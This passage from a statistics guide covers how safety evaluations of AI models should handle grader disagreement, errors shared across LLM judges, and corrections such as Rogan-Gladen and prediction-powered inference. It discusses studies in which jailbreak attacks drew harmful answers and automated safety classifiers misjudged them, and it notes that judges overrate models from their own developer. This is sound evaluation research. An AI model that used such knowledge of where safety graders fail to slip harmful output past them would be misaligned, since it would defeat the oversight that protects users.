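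How an evaluator should choose graders and treat their disagreement depends largely on the purpose of the evaluation. Qualified graders should mostly agree on whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon, so a dissenting rating is probably a mistake. The evaluator can then use only trained experts and average their ratings. If the evaluation is meant to find out whether users would find a reply degrading, disagreement among graders is part of the result. In that case, the evaluator should recruit graders from the people who will use the system and publish the ratings by group as well as overall.

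An average harmful rate doesn't show whether the variance comes from items or graders. Suppose all graders agree that 20% of system A's answers are harmful and the rest are safe. For system B, a fifth of graders consider every answer harmful and the others consider every answer safe. Both systems have a harmful rate of 20%, and a single rating has a variance of 0.16. For A, all of that variance is between items, so 200 items give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. For B, all of it is between graders, so four graders give a standard error of 20 percentage points no matter how many items they rate. Publishing the variance components with the rate would let readers tell the two systems apart, whether they think B's critics are mistaken or are the users whose views matter most.

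## Errors that graders share

Variance components measure how much graders disagree, so they can't detect a mistake that every grader makes. Suppose the policy allows violent scenes in fiction, but all acceptable model graders mark them as harmful. If such scenes make up 5% of a system's answers and the true harmful rate is 15%, the graders will report 20% on average. A correct 95% crossed interval will contain 20% in 95% of studies, even though the studies are meant to estimate the true rate of 15%.

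In the crossed model, these false alarms count as item effects because they raise every grader's ratings of certain items, and their average becomes part of the overall mean μ. A larger study makes the problem worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In the running example, the interval is 14% to 26% with 200 items and four graders, which includes the true value of 15%, but with 2,000 items and 20 graders it narrows to 18% to 22% and excludes the true value.

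Reliability coefficients don't reveal such errors either. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model wrongly credited 10.4% of the checklist points that the answers lacked but rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. Its scores were about half a point too high on average. Yet the reliability coefficient was nearly the same for its ratings (0.522) as for the error-free ones (0.523), though the match was partly a coincidence.

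### How often graders repeat each other's mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

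Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of graders:

effective number = n_g / (1 + (n_g − 1) × φ)

Here φ, the average correlation between two models' errors, was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. This is consistent with Anand's finding that averaging judges reduces their disagreement about as fast as the formula predicts, because Anand measured judges' distance from the panel's average and Kohli measured their distance from the human majority. Some of the "errors" Kohli counted may be defensible, though, because a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most.

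Newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human labels with the ratings of three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and two specialised classifiers. On all seven data sets with graded scales, the automated graders agreed with each other more than with people. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated those errors too. Most of the automated graders also gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven data sets, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the instructions didn't state.

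Choosing more accurate graders may not make a panel's errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even those from different developers.

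### Near-chance accuracy on safety answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, looks for shared errors in safety ratings. The researchers used five attack methods to get four open-weight models to answer 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated about 6,600 of the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four automated safety graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

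The graders did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, and guessing would be right half the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, and in a crossed analysis that agreement would look like precision. One grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three all misjudged.

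However, people labelled only answers that a fifth automated grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this because most attack attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. But this filtering makes the sample much harder to grade than the answers graders ordinarily see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the first grader flags 90 of these and 135 safe ones. A second grader has the same error rates and repeats 108 of the 135 false alarms. It grades about 86% of the 1,000 answers correctly. Among the answers the first grader flagged, it correctly grades nearly all the harmful ones but only 27 of the 135 safe ones, so its accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of each would be about 58%. An accuracy near 50% on pre-flagged answers is therefore strong evidence of shared false alarms, but it doesn't show that these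 graders are useless in general.

The paper's figures also conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also notes that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the answers it flagged. If the percentages are right, it was wrong about only 22%. (The introduction gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

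False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate, because every flagged answer counts as a success. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's *precision* for that attack, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This correction can't add back harmful answers that the grader missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed.

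### Correcting the rate with human labels

A full correction requires human labels for answers the grader passed as well as for those it flagged. The labels provide two quantities. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it passes. The observed harmful rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

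Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose a grader flags 30% of 1,000 answers as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. Of the 300 flagged answers, 180 are harmful and 120 are false alarms, and the grader missed another 20 harmful answers. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision alone would give 18%, because it leaves out those 20 missed answers.

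This grader overstates the harmful rate by half, even though it agrees with people on 86% of answers. Its Cohen's κ, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.63, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using high agreement to justify tests on raw model ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest at "almost perfect" agreement for many common measures. A likely reason is that when a grader has little random error, even a small systematic error looks statistically significant.

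The correction has a cost, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If people have labelled m_0 safe and m_1 harmful answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n_i + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m_0 + θ² × se(1 − se)/m_1] / (se + sp − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The table shows the three terms for 1,000 answers and 100 human labels of each class.

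| Source | Term in the square brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of answers | 0.000210 | 20% |
| Estimate of specificity | 0.000816 | 77% |
| Estimate of sensitivity | 0.000036 | 3% |

The 95% interval extends 8.5 points either side of the corrected rate, versus 2.8 for the uncorrected rate. Uncertainty in specificity contributes most to this width because 80% of the answers are safe, so a small error in the estimated false alarm rate affects many of them. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels unequally between safe and harmful answers. In the example, labeling about 150 safe and 50 harmful answers would narrow the interval to 7.5 points either side.

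A small denominator also magnifies any error in the numerator. The error rates that MLCommons reported for its panel would give a denominator of 0.46, so the correction would more than double the error. A grader with 55% accuracy on a balanced set has a denominator of 0.10, so the correction would multiply the error by ten.

Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than a model judge's corrected scores. If the true rate of harmful answers is 20%, finding 100 of them requires labelling about 500 randomly chosen answers, and those 500 labels are already enough to estimate the rate to within 3.5 points at 95% confidence. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model judges gave a lower variance after correction than the human labels alone. The correction is more useful when a suitable labelled set exists from earlier work.

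Uncertainty about a grader's error rates can decide whether a system passes a safety limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate that the imperfect grader would report. For a limit of 25%, the grader in the example would report 33.75%. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly, a system passes at the 5% significance level when its observed rate is below 31.3%. If the evaluator has estimated them from 100 labels of each class, the observed rate must be below 28.6%. A system with an observed rate of 30% therefore passes in the first case and fails in the second.

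### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any study that combines a few real measurements with many machine predictions. For a harmful rate, the estimator is

estimate = (mean grader rating, unlabelled answers) − (mean of grader rating minus human label, labelled answers)

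Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers in addition to the 1,000 that only the grader rates. The grader flags 60 of the 200, and people consider 40 harmful, so the grader is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from its 30% gives 20%. The variance is the sum of two ordinary sampling variances:

variance = (variance of grader ratings)/n_i + (variance of grader rating minus human label)/m

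where m is the number of labelled answers. Here that is 0.21/1,000 + 0.13/200, for a half-width of 5.7 points.

A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), starts from the human labels and gives the grader a weight λ:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean grader rating, unlabelled − mean grader rating, labelled)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human-only estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI estimate. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance, and in the example that λ is about 0.48. The table compares the methods.

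| Method, with 200 random human labels | Estimate | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader only, uncorrected | 30% | 2.8 |
| Human labels only | 20% | 5.5 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 20% | 7.4 |
| PPI | 20% | 5.7 |
| PPI++ | 20% | 4.4 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction in large samples. In the example, the original PPI is still slightly worse than ignoring the grader, while PPI++ makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 311. Arawjo suggests using a grader if the squared correlation between its ratings and human labels is at least 0.4 (here it is 0.43), and not using it if the squared correlation is below 0.2. Arawjo's software will not calculate corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels.

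PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those under test. If the evaluator used an old set with 100 harmful and 100 safe answers, the grader would overstate the harmful rate on that set by only 2.5 points, and PPI would give 27.5%. The sensitivity-specificity correction would still give 20%, as long as the grader's error rates were the same in both sets. It is therefore better when the labelled set has a different mix of answers, as Lee and colleagues argue, while PPI++ is better for a fresh random sample.

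The evaluator also shouldn't use the same labels to improve the grader's instructions and to correct its ratings. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for inference. A grader tuned on the labelled answers would look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

### Error rates that differ between systems

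A correction based on one system's answers can be wrong for another's. Suppose systems A and B both have a true harmful rate of 20%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.85 for A and 0.90 for B, perhaps because A discusses dangerous topics at length when it refuses. The grader reports 30% for A and 26% for B. If the evaluator applies A's error rates to both, the corrected rates are 20% and 14.7%, so the correction widens a false difference from 4 points to 5.3. The difference in specificity is a system-by-grader interaction, but the crossed analysis can't detect it if all graders react to A the same way.

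*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a far larger error on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected ratings | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
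| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with labels for each system | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because the judge was much less able to tell right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also did not contain the true value. Fiedler chose biology as a contrast to mathematics, a better-behaved subject. In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal, but the shared correction still reported a significant difference.

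Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when either is low or differs between systems. Kim and colleagues advise checking each judge against correct answers for every system it grades. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Labeling each system's outputs separately doubles the number of labels needed to compare two systems, but it is the only way to find out whether one set would have worked for both.

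### The human labels are ratings too

These corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and acknowledge this as a limitation. If one person supplies all the labels, the corrected rate estimates what that person would report if they labelled every answer. A strict labeller raises the corrected rate, just as a strict grader raises an uncorrected one.

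The interval therefore needs a term for the labellers. If n_h people each label all m answers and the evaluator uses their average, the variance of the PPI estimate becomes

(variance of grader ratings)/n_i + (variance of grader rating minus mean human label)/m + σ²_h/n_h

where σ²_h is the variance in severity between labellers. The second term already includes their reactions to particular answers. Suppose one person supplied the 200 labels in the example, and labellers' severities have a standard deviation of about 3 points, as in the running example. The half-width then rises from 5.7 to 8.5 points, and no number of additional labels from that person could bring it below 6.2. These figures take σ²_h as known. An evaluator who estimates it from three or four labellers needs the larger multipliers for small panels.

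Dubois and colleagues' statistical model with separate distributions for human and model graders can handle both problems together. It estimates the model graders' shared bias relative to people as the difference between the two group averages, with a wider interval when fewer people supply labels. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the two groups as equivalent if the whole interval lies within about 0.18 of zero in log-odds. At a harmful rate of 20%, that allows a bias of about 3 percentage points, which may be too much for a result close to a safety limit.

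People can share mistakes as well, and a correction based on their labels will reproduce them. In DICES-350, for example, there was a 26-point gap between experts and the crowd, so a corrected score would depend heavily on which group supplied the labels. Evaluators can sometimes check the harm directly, such as by running malicious code in an isolated environment. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead rated whether the system tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would have failed. A rate corrected with their labels therefore measures willingness to help with a harmful request, not how dangerous the help would be.
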